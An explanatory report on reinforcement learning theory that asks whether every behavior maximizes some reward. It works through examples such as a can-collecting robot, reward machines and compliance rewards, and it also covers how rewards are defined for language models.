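# Does Every Behavior Maximize Some Reward? What Changes When Actions Are Counted as Part of the State

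## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its designers express what they want from it by choosing what earns reward. Economists and decision theorists similarly describe people as maximizing a quantity called utility. Both descriptions make it natural to ask what an agent is maximizing and to treat the answer as its goal.

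For any fixed way of acting, there is a reward that it maximizes, provided the reward may depend on the actions or on everything that has happened so far. For example, suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches. If we record the twitch it makes at each moment, we can define a reward of 1 for making exactly that twitch at that moment and 0 for doing anything else. The robot earns 1 at every moment, and no other behavior could earn more, so the robot maximizes this reward.

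We learn almost nothing about the robot from this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives several descriptions that fit a creature twitching on the ground equally well. It may have a utility of 1 for whatever it does in each detailed history of the world, and 0 otherwise. It may care about outcomes and happen to favor the exact course the universe is taking, twitches included. Or it may be indifferent between all outcomes. These would be very different creatures, but we couldn't tell from the twitching which one we were watching. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply from the same debate, extends the recipe to every object in the universe, with a utility of 1 for the actual consequences of the object's behavior and 0 for any others, so that even a rock counts as a perfect maximizer.

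Still, people who say that an agent maximizes a reward often mean something that could be false. We need some terms to distinguish the empty version of the statement from the informative ones.

### A decision process with two states

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, described in chapter 3 of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. These probabilities are called the transitions.

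The chapter gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns 1 point. Searching drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot loses 3 points and someone has to rescue it, which leaves it fully charged. The chapter leaves the other quantities as symbols, but the whole process fits in a table if we use round numbers (two cans for a search, one for a wait, and even odds for each random outcome).

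| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 0.5 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. One example, which this report calls the careful policy, is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. A history is the full sequence of states and actions so far, and a completed history is also called a trajectory.

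The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If the discount factor is 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second at 0.9 of its size, the third at 0.81. Suppose the robot starts on a high battery, searches and runs the battery low, searches again and needs a rescue, then searches a third time. Its rewards are 2, −3 and 2, and its return over the three steps is

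2 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × 2 = 2 − 2.7 + 1.62 = 0.92.

Had it recharged on the second step, the return would have been 2 + 0 + 1.62 = 3.62.

Chance decides which trajectory the robot actually gets, so a comparison of policies has to use averages. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state. For the careful policy, running on without end, the values of the two states satisfy

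V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)), and V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(high) = 2 + 0.855 × V(high), so V(high) is about 13.8. From the same start, always waiting has a value of 10, and always searching has a value of 8.75. No policy does better than the careful one with these numbers.

### What a reward can depend on

A state-only reward depends only on the agent's current state, such as 1 point for each step on a high battery. An action-dependent reward depends on the state and the action taken there. A reward on transitions also depends on the next state. The table above requires this kind, because a search on a low battery earns 2 points if the battery lasts and loses 3 if it dies. A history-dependent reward can depend on everything up to the present, such as 1 point for a search, but only after three waits in a row.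 A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step, so all of these are Markov except the last.

Averaging turns a reward on transitions into an action-dependent one. A search on a low battery earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5 points on average, and putting −0.5 in both rows would not change the value of any policy as long as the odds stay even. A better battery would change the odds, so the average would have to be recalculated even though the original two rewards stayed the same.

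An action-dependent reward is enough for the twitching robot if its twitch depends only on its present state. If it twitches differently each time it is in the same state, either the reward has to depend on the history or the state has to contain something like a clock. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property, the condition that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, as a restriction on the state. The state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so it may include memory, such as a clock. The same reward can therefore depend on the history when the state is described sparsely but be Markov when the description is fuller.

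### Winning and tying

A policy is weakly optimal if no other policy has a higher value, though others may tie with it. It is strictly optimal if its value is higher than that of every policy that acts differently in a situation that actually comes up. The careful policy is strictly optimal for the can-collecting robot.

The difference matters because weak optimality comes so cheaply. Give the robot 1 point per step whatever it does, and every policy has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Every policy is weakly optimal under this constant reward and none is strictly optimal. This is the indifferent creature on Grace's list. (The reward must really be constant. A common reward for teaching a robot to escape from a maze is −1 for each step before it gets out. That looks constant, but the penalties stop at the exit, so the quickest way out wins.)

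Unlike the constant reward, the reward written for the twitching robot makes the listed twitches strictly optimal. The robot's value is again 10, but a single wrong twitch on the third step would lower the total to 9.19. Requiring strict optimality therefore rules out the constant reward but not the twitch reward, so it cannot be the only test. It does rule out any policy that mixes actions at random in a situation that comes up, because the policy's value is an average over the fixed choices it mixes, and the best of those does at least as well.

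### Expected utility and the reward hypothesis

Decision theory asks a related question about preferences. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and an outcome can be anything from a piece of fruit to a whole trajectory. An agent maximizes expected utility if there is some function that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

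- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

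The utilities are then fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first yields an apple on heads and the second a banana, while both yield chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) repeats a well-known practical argument for transitivity, which is that an agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of trades that brings it back to what it had at the start, with less money.

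All four axioms restrict how preferences fit together, but not what the preferences are about. Grace imagines a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not taken the money for nothing, because the traveler wanted a few days in Paris followed by a return, and got that. If outcomes are whole trajectories, a preference for one exact series of twitches satisfies the axioms as well as a preference for money does. This fact is central to the dispute over whether such theorems show that capable machines will pursue goals.

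Bowling and colleagues derive reward from utility by defining the reward for a step as the utility of the history after it minus the utility of the history before it. The rewards along a trajectory then add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. In general, this reward depends on the history, and computing it can require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent may not have. To guarantee a Markov reward, they need a fifth axiom, about how preferences behave when an extra step comes first.

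That work responds to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed and his textbook with Andrew Barto states in full. The hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose can be understood, without losing anything important, as maximizing the expected sum over time of a single number the agent receives, called the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the implicit assumptions that the field should relax. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it.

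The hypothesis starts from a goal that somebody has and holds that a reward can express it, whereas the claim about the twitching robot starts from behavior and constructs a reward for it, whether or not there was ever a goal. The twitch reward also goes against the textbook's main advice to designers, that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." A chess program, for example, should earn reward for winning and not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it may find a way to capture pieces and lose. The twitch reward specifies only how to act, and nobody could have written it without already having the list of twitches, so the robot has nothing left to work out. Bowling and colleagues raise much the same worry about defining goals in terms of behavior, which can reduce intelligence to carrying out a policy that the goal already specifies.

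### Questions for anyone judging the claim

"Behavior" could mean one recorded run of twitches, or it could mean a policy, which also covers what the robot would have done in situations that never arose. Far more rewards are consistent with a recording than with a policy. Even a complete policy does not determine what the agent believes, and Levine notes that the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. In one of his examples, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. An observer who saw only the drop could just as well conclude that the drone had an accurate map and the goal of delivering to the highway.

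If the reward can depend on actions or on the whole history, a suitable reward exists for any definite list of actions, so finding one is not evidence of anything. If the reward can depend only on the state, a suitable one may not exist, as the can-collecting robot shows. If the high state earns more than the low one, the best course on a high battery is to wait, which keeps it high. If the low state earns more, the best course on a low battery is to wait there and never recharge. If the two earn the same, every policy ties. So no reward on those two states makes the careful policy strictly optimal, even though that policy is sensible.

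Judging the claim also requires specifying what the reward must reproduce. The weakest requirement is that it make one policy weakly optimal, and a stronger one is that it make that policy strictly optimal. A user may also want every policy in an acceptable set to score higher than every policy outside it, or want the reward to reproduce a full ranking. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences over behavior that it represents. On that view, we must specify which preferences a reward has to match before we can judge whether it is correct.

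The last test is whether the reward predicts anything that was not used to write it. The forum reply that made every object a maximizer emphasizes whether treating a thing as a maximizer is useful to the person making the predictions. For example, the can-collecting robot could have either of two rewards. The original gives points for cans and a penalty for rescues. The other gives 1 point for searching on a high battery and 1 point for recharging on a low one, and no other points. The careful policy is strictly optimal under both, so watching the robot in its present office cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ if the robot gets a battery that never dies, however long it searches on a low charge. The best policy under the first reward is then to search all the time, for a value of 20, while under the second it is still to recharge whenever the battery is low.

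## Moving actions and history into the state

If the state is only one of two battery levels, no reward on states makes the can-collecting robot's careful policy strictly optimal. A reward on states can do so if the state also records the robot's previous battery level and action, because the reward can then depend on each action one step after the robot takes it.

### Paying for an action one step later

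Suppose the reward R(s, a) depends on the state s and the action a, and the discount factor is γ. The rewriting then has four steps.

1. Make each new state a record of the previous state, the last action and the current state, written (s, a, s′).
2. Add one starting state for each old state, because at the first moment there is no last action to record. Starting states pay 0.
3. Keep the old actions and probabilities. If action a′ leads from s′ to s″ half the time, it also leads from the record (s, a, s′) to the record (s′, a′, s″) half the time.
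4. Pay R(s, a)/γ on arrival in the record (s, a, s′).

Dividing by γ corrects the timing. In the old process, the first action earns its reward at once and the reward counts in full. In the new process, the payment has to wait for the next state, when rewards count at only γ of their size. The old return is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and the new return is

0 + γ × R(s₀, a₀)/γ + γ² × R(s₁, a₁)/γ + γ³ × R(s₂, a₂)/γ + …,

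which is the same sum. (If a task stops after a fixed number of steps, the new version has to run for one step more, so that the last action also earns its reward.)

Because the record includes the current state, the same steps work for a reward on transitions. The can-collecting robot has seven possible transitions and two starting states, which make nine new states. With a discount factor of 0.9, their rewards are as follows.

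| Previous battery | Last action | Current battery | State-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | high | 0 |
| (start) | none | low | 0 |
| high | search | high | 2.22 |
| high | search | low | 2.22 |
| high | wait | high | 1.11 |
| low | search | low | 2.22 |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | −3.33 |
| low | wait | low | 1.11 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 |

The robot that searched three times and needed a rescue after the second search had a return of 0.92. In the new process, it starts in a state with reward 0 and then passes through states with rewards 2.22, −3.33 and 2.22. After discounting, these rewards sum to 2 − 2.7 + 1.62 = 0.92, the same return as before. The careful policy also keeps its value and is still strictly optimal, now under a reward that depends only on the state.

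Without the correction, every return would be 0.9 times as large, but the ranking of policies would stay the same. The correction affects decisions when a designer moves only part of a reward. Suppose a robot gains points for its state and loses points for each action. If the designer moves the action penalty into the next state without the correction, a penalty of 1 point counts as only 0.9, which can change the robot's choice when two options are close.

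Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version, in which the reward for a given transition can be random. Their new states also record the reward the agent received. They match each path through the old process with a path through the new one, then show step by step that the two have the same probability. The separate starting states are necessary because otherwise the first state would already contain an action, and the agent's policy would influence where it starts.

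### How much to record

The last action and the current state are not enough to determine the can-collecting robot's reward, because the reward also depends on the state in which it took that action. If the robot has just searched and its battery is high, it may have searched on a high battery and earned 2 points, or it may have run out of power and lost 3.

Sometimes the missing state can be worked out. On an open grid, a robot that has just moved up must have come from the cell below. But if the robot stays in place when it bumps into a wall, a robot just below a wall after choosing "up" may have come from the cell below or been there already.

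The state can also include past actions because they have not yet taken effect. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard treatment of a constant delay, which adds all pending actions to the last observed state. With 10 states, 4 actions and a delay of three steps, this gives 10 × 4³ = 640 states. No other history is needed here, because the last observed state and the pending actions determine the probabilities of what comes next.

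For the full record, Ma and Yu count one new state for each combination of previous state, action, current state and possible reward, plus the starting states. With 10 states, 4 actions and a fixed reward for each transition, that gives 10 × 4 × 10 + 10 = 410 new states. Many of these may be impossible to reach. If each action in a given state can lead to only two next states, 90 remain.

One smaller construction splits each step in two. When the agent chooses an action, it first enters a waypoint that records the old state and the action, collects the reward there, and then moves to the next state. This takes 10 ordinary states and 40 waypoints, or 50 states in all. Each step now takes two ticks, so the discount factor per tick becomes the square root of the old one, and the timing correction divides the reward by that square root. The agent chooses actions only in the ordinary states, so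 its policy gains no memory.

Huang (2022) defines rewards on states in *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* and considers this at least as general as defining them on actions. Huang converts action rewards to state rewards by pairing the current state with the reward just earned. If the 10-state process has only three different reward values, there are at most 30 such pairs plus the starting states. This takes fewer states than the full record, but they fit only the reward that produced them, while the full record works with any other reward on the same transitions.

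### Rewards that depend on the whole history

If a reward depends on everything that has happened, the most general solution is to treat the entire history as the state. The possible histories form a tree, with a new branch for each combination of an action and a next state. Any reward on histories is a state-only reward on this tree, because every point in the tree can have its own reward. But the tree grows very fast. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be 40 histories after one step, 64,000 after three and about 10 quadrillion after ten. The agent also never returns to a state within a run, because its history only gets longer.

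Most rewards depend on only a few facts about the past. For the twitching robot, a clock and a record of its last twitch are enough. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The main fact to add to the state there is the time since the last pill.

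They call such a problem a decision process with non-Markovian rewards. It has ordinary states, actions and transition probabilities, but its reward depends on the sequence of states so far. In their simplest example, the process moves between two states, one where a condition holds and one where it does not, and the agent earns a reward only the first time the condition holds. Adding one bit to record whether the condition has held before turns the two states into four, only one of which gives a reward.

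An enlarged process is equivalent to the original if each new state corresponds to one old state, the same actions lead to matching next states with the same probabilities, and the new reward equals the old one along every matching history. Thiébaux and colleagues show that matching policies then have the same value, so solving the enlarged process also solves the original. Finding a small equivalent process can take a lot of computation. A quick translation may keep distinctions that don't affect the reward, and these add to the computation needed for planning.

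### Fetching coffee with a reward machine

A reward machine is a compact way to specify the necessary memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of memory states, with rules for how events move the agent between them and what reward it earns for each move. One of their tasks is to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. It needs two memory states while the task is under way, "empty-handed" and "carrying", and two that end it, "delivered" and "failed".

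*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces a successful run on a 12-by-9 grid with a coffee machine at (3, 6) and the office at (4, 4).

| Action | Cell | Event | Memory state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 6) | none | empty-handed | none |
| left | (3, 6) | gets coffee | carrying | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | carrying | 0 |
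| down | (4, 5) | none | carrying | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | reaches office | delivered | 1 |

A robot that walked straight down from (4, 6) would take the same last step, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), and earn nothing. A reward that depends only on cells and actions must be the same for both arrivals. If the state consists of the cell and the memory state, the reward becomes Markov.

The reward can also be made to depend only on the state. The robot receives 1/γ when it enters the state that combines the office cell with "delivered", and the task ends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original reward of 1 comes with the fourth action and counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. The new reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, comes one step later and counts as (1/0.9) × 0.9⁴, which is also 0.729. If the robot kept working after the delivery, "just delivered" and "delivered earlier" would have to be separate memory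 states, or it would collect the reward again at every step.

The grid has 108 cells, so there are at most 216 combinations of a cell and a working memory state, compared with more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. The memory needs more states when the reward depends on more distinctions. In a variant from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), strong coffee earns 2 points at the office and weak coffee earns 1, so the memory needs a separate "carrying" state for each.

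Tracking several such tasks at once multiplies the memory needed. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives each rewarded pattern its own small machine, and the enlarged state combines the states of all the machines with the original state. Five machines with three states each would turn 10 original states into as many as 2,430.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also point out that a reward machine cannot support a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of visits to a cell, because its memory is finite. If a run has a known maximum length, the machine can count up to that length, but this adds a memory state for every possible count.

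### Keeping a running total

Sometimes the useful memory is a number, such as the points earned so far. Suppose the can-collecting robot has to finish its shift with at least 5 points and has one step left and a low battery. If it has 4 points, it should wait, which earns the last point for certain. If it has 3, only a search can get it to 5, so it should take the risk. The battery level and the time are the same in both cases, but the best action depends on the points.

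Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of memory is enough for a large class of goals. If a task has a fixed length and a deterministic reward for each state and action, and the goal depends only on how likely each total reward is, then an agent that knows its state, the time and its running total can do as well as one that remembers everything. It may have to choose some actions at random.

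Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a similar method for an agent whose goal is to maximize its average result over the worst few percent of cases. The agent starts with a budget and subtracts each reward it receives. When the state includes the remaining budget, some policy that uses no other memory and no randomness is optimal. Designers of agents with constraints sometimes also add to the state the constraints' multipliers, which determine how heavily violations are penalized.

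### What changes for the agent

The rewriting preserves the returns of matching policies in every run. Averaging a reward defined on transitions preserves only the expected return and removes some of the variation, so a risky policy looks safer than it is. Ma and Yu compare the two methods for a shop that can stock two units of a product and faces random demand. They estimate the probabilities of different returns under a fixed ordering policy and check the estimates against simulations. The largest error in the estimated probability of a return below some threshold is 0.145 with averaged rewards and 0.012 with enlarged states.

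Adding actions to the state gives the agent more to learn. A simple learning program may keep a table with one estimate for each pair of state and available action. For the can-collecting robot, the original table has 5 entries. In the nine-state version, a high battery appears in five states and a low battery in four, so the table has 22 entries. The future is the same in all five high-battery states, but the program has to learn the estimates for each one separately.

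Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this waste by reusing each experience for every memory state. If the coffee robot wanders into the office empty-handed, an ordinary learner finds out only that this is a poor way to get coffee. Their method also calculates what would have happened if the robot had been carrying coffee, so the robot learns a route for delivering it. This calculation is possible because the memory state affects the reward but not how the robot moves. When the estimates are stored in a table, the method still converges to an optimal policy, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

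The agent also has to keep its memory up to date. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) covers what this involves after training. An ordinary agent can usually run without seeing any rewards at that point, because its policy needs only the state. An agent whose state includes a running total of rewards still needs the rewards, or a learned model that estimates them, to update that total. A reward machine similarly depends on detecting events. If a sensor wrongly reports that the robot has picked up coffee, the robot will head for the office without it. Parac and colleagues therefore have the agent track the probability of each memory state.

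Enlarging the state also changes which policies count as memoryless. On the coffee run, the robot passes through (4, 6) twice and must turn left the first time and go down the second. A fixed policy that depends only on the current cell cannot do both, but one that also depends on the memory state can. This second policy counts as memoryless on the enlarged states, even though its actions depend on the history of cells. The coffee task requires such additional policies, but they bring no benefit for a Markov reward and an expected return, because some memoryless policy on the original states is already optimal.

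An observer can sometimes infer a reward machine from such behavior. If an agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses this fact to show that the observer needs to consider only histories no longer than the number of original states times the square of the largest possible number of memory states. For 108 cells and at most four memory states, that is 1,728 steps. The inferred machine may still differ from the original, since several machines can lead to the same behavior.

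### Language models already have their actions in the state

A language model writes text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual way to treat this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the choice of the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and the transition adds that token to the text. *From r to Q* (2024) uses the same setup and also derives rewards from a language model's probabilities. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so all the randomness lies in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

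Generating text one token at a time needs no rewriting, because the last token of the new text is the action and the rest is the previous state. Any reward on states and actions is therefore already a reward on the next state. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token earns 0 except the one that ends the response, which earns the score for the whole response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes this final reward directly as a function of the finished text. Neither paper uses discounting, so the rewards need no correction for timing.

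The states of a language model therefore form a tree of all possible histories. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 33 trillion possible three-token continuations. No table could hold an estimate for each of them, and training works only because the neural network applies what it learns from some texts to others. A policy that depends only on the current state can still use every word of the conversation. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also rules out much less than it did for the robot with two battery levels, because even a reward for producing one exact sequence of tokens, the counterpart of the twitch reward, meets this requirement.

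## Writing a reward that makes a given policy optimal

If a reward can depend on actions, we can make a policy optimal by rewarding the agent for following it. The agent gets 1 whenever it does what the policy would do in its situation and 0 otherwise. We call this the compliance reward for that policy. The twitch reward was one example. The can-collecting robot's rival reward was another, with 1 point for searching on a high battery and 1 for recharging on a low one.

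The recipe also works for a foolish policy. Suppose the robot waits when its battery is high and searches when it is low, so it searches only when it might need a rescue. Starting on a low battery, this policy has a value of about 7.3 under the original reward, compared with 12.4 for the careful policy. Under the compliance reward for the foolish policy, the foolish policy has a value of 10 and the careful policy has a value of 0.

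### The proof and where it appears

Let π be a policy that never randomizes, and let π(h) be the action it takes after the history h. We assume that every run goes on forever. The compliance reward is R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

1. No step pays more than 1, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
2. The policy π earns 1 at every step, so it reaches this maximum and is at least weakly optimal.
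3. If another policy has a probability p of deviating from π after t steps, it loses at least p × γᵗ on average. Its value is therefore lower, and π is strictly optimal.

For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that deviates with probability 0.1 on the third step and otherwise always complies has a value of 10 − 0.1 × 0.81 = 9.919. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, because π earns 1 in every situation the agent might meet. If π depends only on the current state, its compliance reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

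*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives this construction for an agent whose action we know after every possible history. Shah uses it to argue that we can describe any agent as an expected-utility maximizer, whether or not it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

Shah credits the same idea to an earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training one system to predict what a user wants and using its predictions to reward another. To justify the hope that some reward could rule out every kind of unwanted behavior, they consider the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. They argue that if the agent earns a reward every few steps exactly when its history so far belongs to H, any optimal policy will stay within H.

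The stated condition, that H is not empty, is slightly too weak. The argument works if some policy can stay within H however chance turns out. Suppose the acceptable histories are those in which the can-collecting robot starts by searching and its battery stays high. Such histories exist, but half of all searches drain the battery, so no policy can guarantee one.

A reward based on H can also be more useful than a compliance reward, because a user may be able to recognize an acceptable history without knowing how to produce one. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks, though not of yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is about as hard as giving it. They also list questions the existence proof leaves open, including whether a system could represent the reward and learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback.

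*RM-R1* (2025), a paper on language models that judge answers, gives a one-step version of the same proof. A policy gives one answer to each input and earns 1 if the answer matches a reference answer. Its score is the probability of a match, so a policy that is wrong on a share δ of the inputs scores 1 − δ. A policy scores 1 only if it matches the reference on all inputs, except possibly those with probability zero. Unlike with the compliance reward, the reference answers here come first and the policy has to find them.

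### When a run can end

The proof assumes that every run goes on forever. If runs can end, an agent may earn more by breaking the policy once and then following it for longer.

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway between a closet and a kitchen. Its policy is to enter the closet and then switch itself off, which ends the run. If it is ever in the kitchen, the policy is to stand still there. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the policy earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the robot goes to the kitchen instead, it earns nothing for that step but 1 for every later step it stands still, for a total of

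0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

So under the compliance reward, the policy earns less than one that deviates from it. A longer run before the shutdown doesn't solve the problem if the robot can still avoid the last step. Complying at that step earns 1 more point, whereas deviating once and then complying forever earns a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 for any discount factor γ above 0.5.

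The compliance reward equals a bonus of 1 for every step the run lasts minus a penalty of 1 for each deviation. If all runs last equally long, every policy gets the same total bonus, so only the penalty affects how policies rank. If runs can end early, the bonus favors policies that keep the run going.

The simplest fix is to keep only the penalty, so compliance earns 0 and deviation earns −1. The robot then earns 0 for switching itself off in the closet and −1 for going to the kitchen. No total can be above 0, and later compliance can't make up for a deviation, so the policy is strictly optimal however long the runs last. This also works without discounting, when a positive reward for compliance can add up to infinity for both the policy and competing policies.

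*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this penalty reward to prove its Proposition 3, which states that in every environment, every policy is optimal under some reward. The proof consists of writing the reward down. The result applies to policies that depend only on the current state, and the paper presents it as the counterpart of Leike and colleagues' argument about histories.

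Another repair, the forfeit reward, is to give 1 for each step of compliance and nothing from the first deviation on. The robot earns 1.9 in the closet and 0 in the kitchen. This works in general because a policy that deviates earns the same as the given policy until its first deviation and nothing from that step on, while the given policy earns at least 1 more point. Leike and colleagues' reward has the same form if H contains only the histories that the policy could produce, because one wrong action keeps a history outside H forever.

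The penalty reward and the forfeit reward differ after a mistake. If a motor fault sends the robot to the kitchen, standing still remains the best choice there under the penalty reward, but every choice is worth 0 under the forfeit reward. The forfeit reward also depends on whether the agent has deviated earlier, while the penalty reward depends only on the current state and action if the policy depends only on the current state.

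The penalty reward is also easier to learn from. An agent that starts by choosing at random among four actions, one of which complies, has about a 1 in a million chance of complying ten times in a row. Under the forfeit reward, it would therefore almost never discover which action is rewarded on the tenth step. The penalty reward gives it information about every action it tries. Leike and colleagues list overly sparse rewards among the reasons a trained agent may not behave optimally even when its reward is correct.

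### Situations that never come up

Skalse and colleagues add that a deterministic policy will be the only optimal policy under their reward. This is true only if we ignore what policies would do in situations they never reach. Suppose the can-collecting robot starts on a high battery, and its policy is to wait when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Waiting keeps the battery high, so the robot never recharges. A policy of waiting on a high battery and searching on a low one leads to the same behavior, so the two policies have the same value under every reward.

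The tie remains even if every state is reachable, as Skalse and colleagues assume. The robot could reach a low battery by searching when its battery is high, but neither policy does this. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar two-state example in which two policies differ only in the state that neither reaches. No reward can rank one policy above the other, whether the reward is Markov or depends on the history. The tie disappears if the robot sometimes starts on a low battery, because its choice there then affects the reward it receives.

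### Policies that randomize

Skalse and colleagues' reward also works for policies that choose actions at random. The reward is 0 for any action the policy has some chance of taking and −1 for any other action. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, each move has a reward of 0, so the robot's policy is optimal, but always playing rock is optimal too.

A different reward would not avoid this tie, because a random mixture of actions earns only the average of what those actions earn. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that each Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only actions from those sets. So whenever a random mixture is optimal, every policy that always picks one of its actions in each state is optimal too.

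Making the reward depend on the history does not help, because the same averaging applies. For example, we could reward the robot for playing each move equally often over a long match, but a fixed cycle of rock, paper, scissors would achieve this more reliably than random play.

Rewarding each action in proportion to how often a policy takes it can make that policy suboptimal. Suppose a robot calls a coin toss, choosing heads 70% of the time and tails 30%. If the reward is 0.7 for calling heads and 0.3 for calling tails, the robot's policy earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per call. Always calling heads earns 0.7, so the robot's policy is not even weakly optimal.

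An observer who assumes that an agent is optimal therefore learns nothing about its reward from the exact probabilities of its actions. For this reason, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how to infer rewards from behavior, records only which actions an optimal policy takes. It also considers models of behavior in which the probabilities do matter, such as one where the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are.

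With such a bonus, a particular mixture can be the only best policy. Suppose the coin-calling robot's reward for each call is the natural logarithm of the probability the given policy assigns to it, which is −0.36 for heads and −1.20 for tails. Under that policy, the average reward is −0.61 and the entropy is 0.61, so the total is 0. Always calling heads scores −0.36, because its entropy is zero, and calling heads half the time scores about −0.09. No other mixture reaches 0. But the robot is now maximizing more than expected reward, since the bonus depends on its choice probabilities and not only on what happens.

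### Using only the original states

In all these constructions, the reward depends on the agent's actions. To see what happens when it can't, suppose a robot is equally likely to start in room A or room B. Each starting room has a door to room X and a door to room Y. Once the robot enters X or Y, it stays there forever. Its policy is to go to X from A and to Y from B.

Suppose the reward depends only on the room, with x points for each step in X and y points for each step in Y. The starting rooms may have rewards too, but the robot's choice does not affect them. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to X is worth 0.9x + 0.81x + … = 9x, and going to Y is worth 9y. The policy is strictly optimal only if 9x is greater than 9y, so that the robot goes to X from A, and also less than 9y, so that it goes to Y from B, which is impossible.

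The table compares the four deterministic policies, leaving out the rewards for the starting rooms. The last column uses an action-dependent reward that is 1 for choosing the door to X in room A or the door to Y in room B, and 0 for everything else.

| From A | From B | Value with a reward on rooms | Value with a reward on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 4.5x + 4.5y | 1 |
| Y | X | 4.5x + 4.5y | 0 |
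| X | X | 9x | 0.5 |
| Y | Y | 9y | 0.5 |

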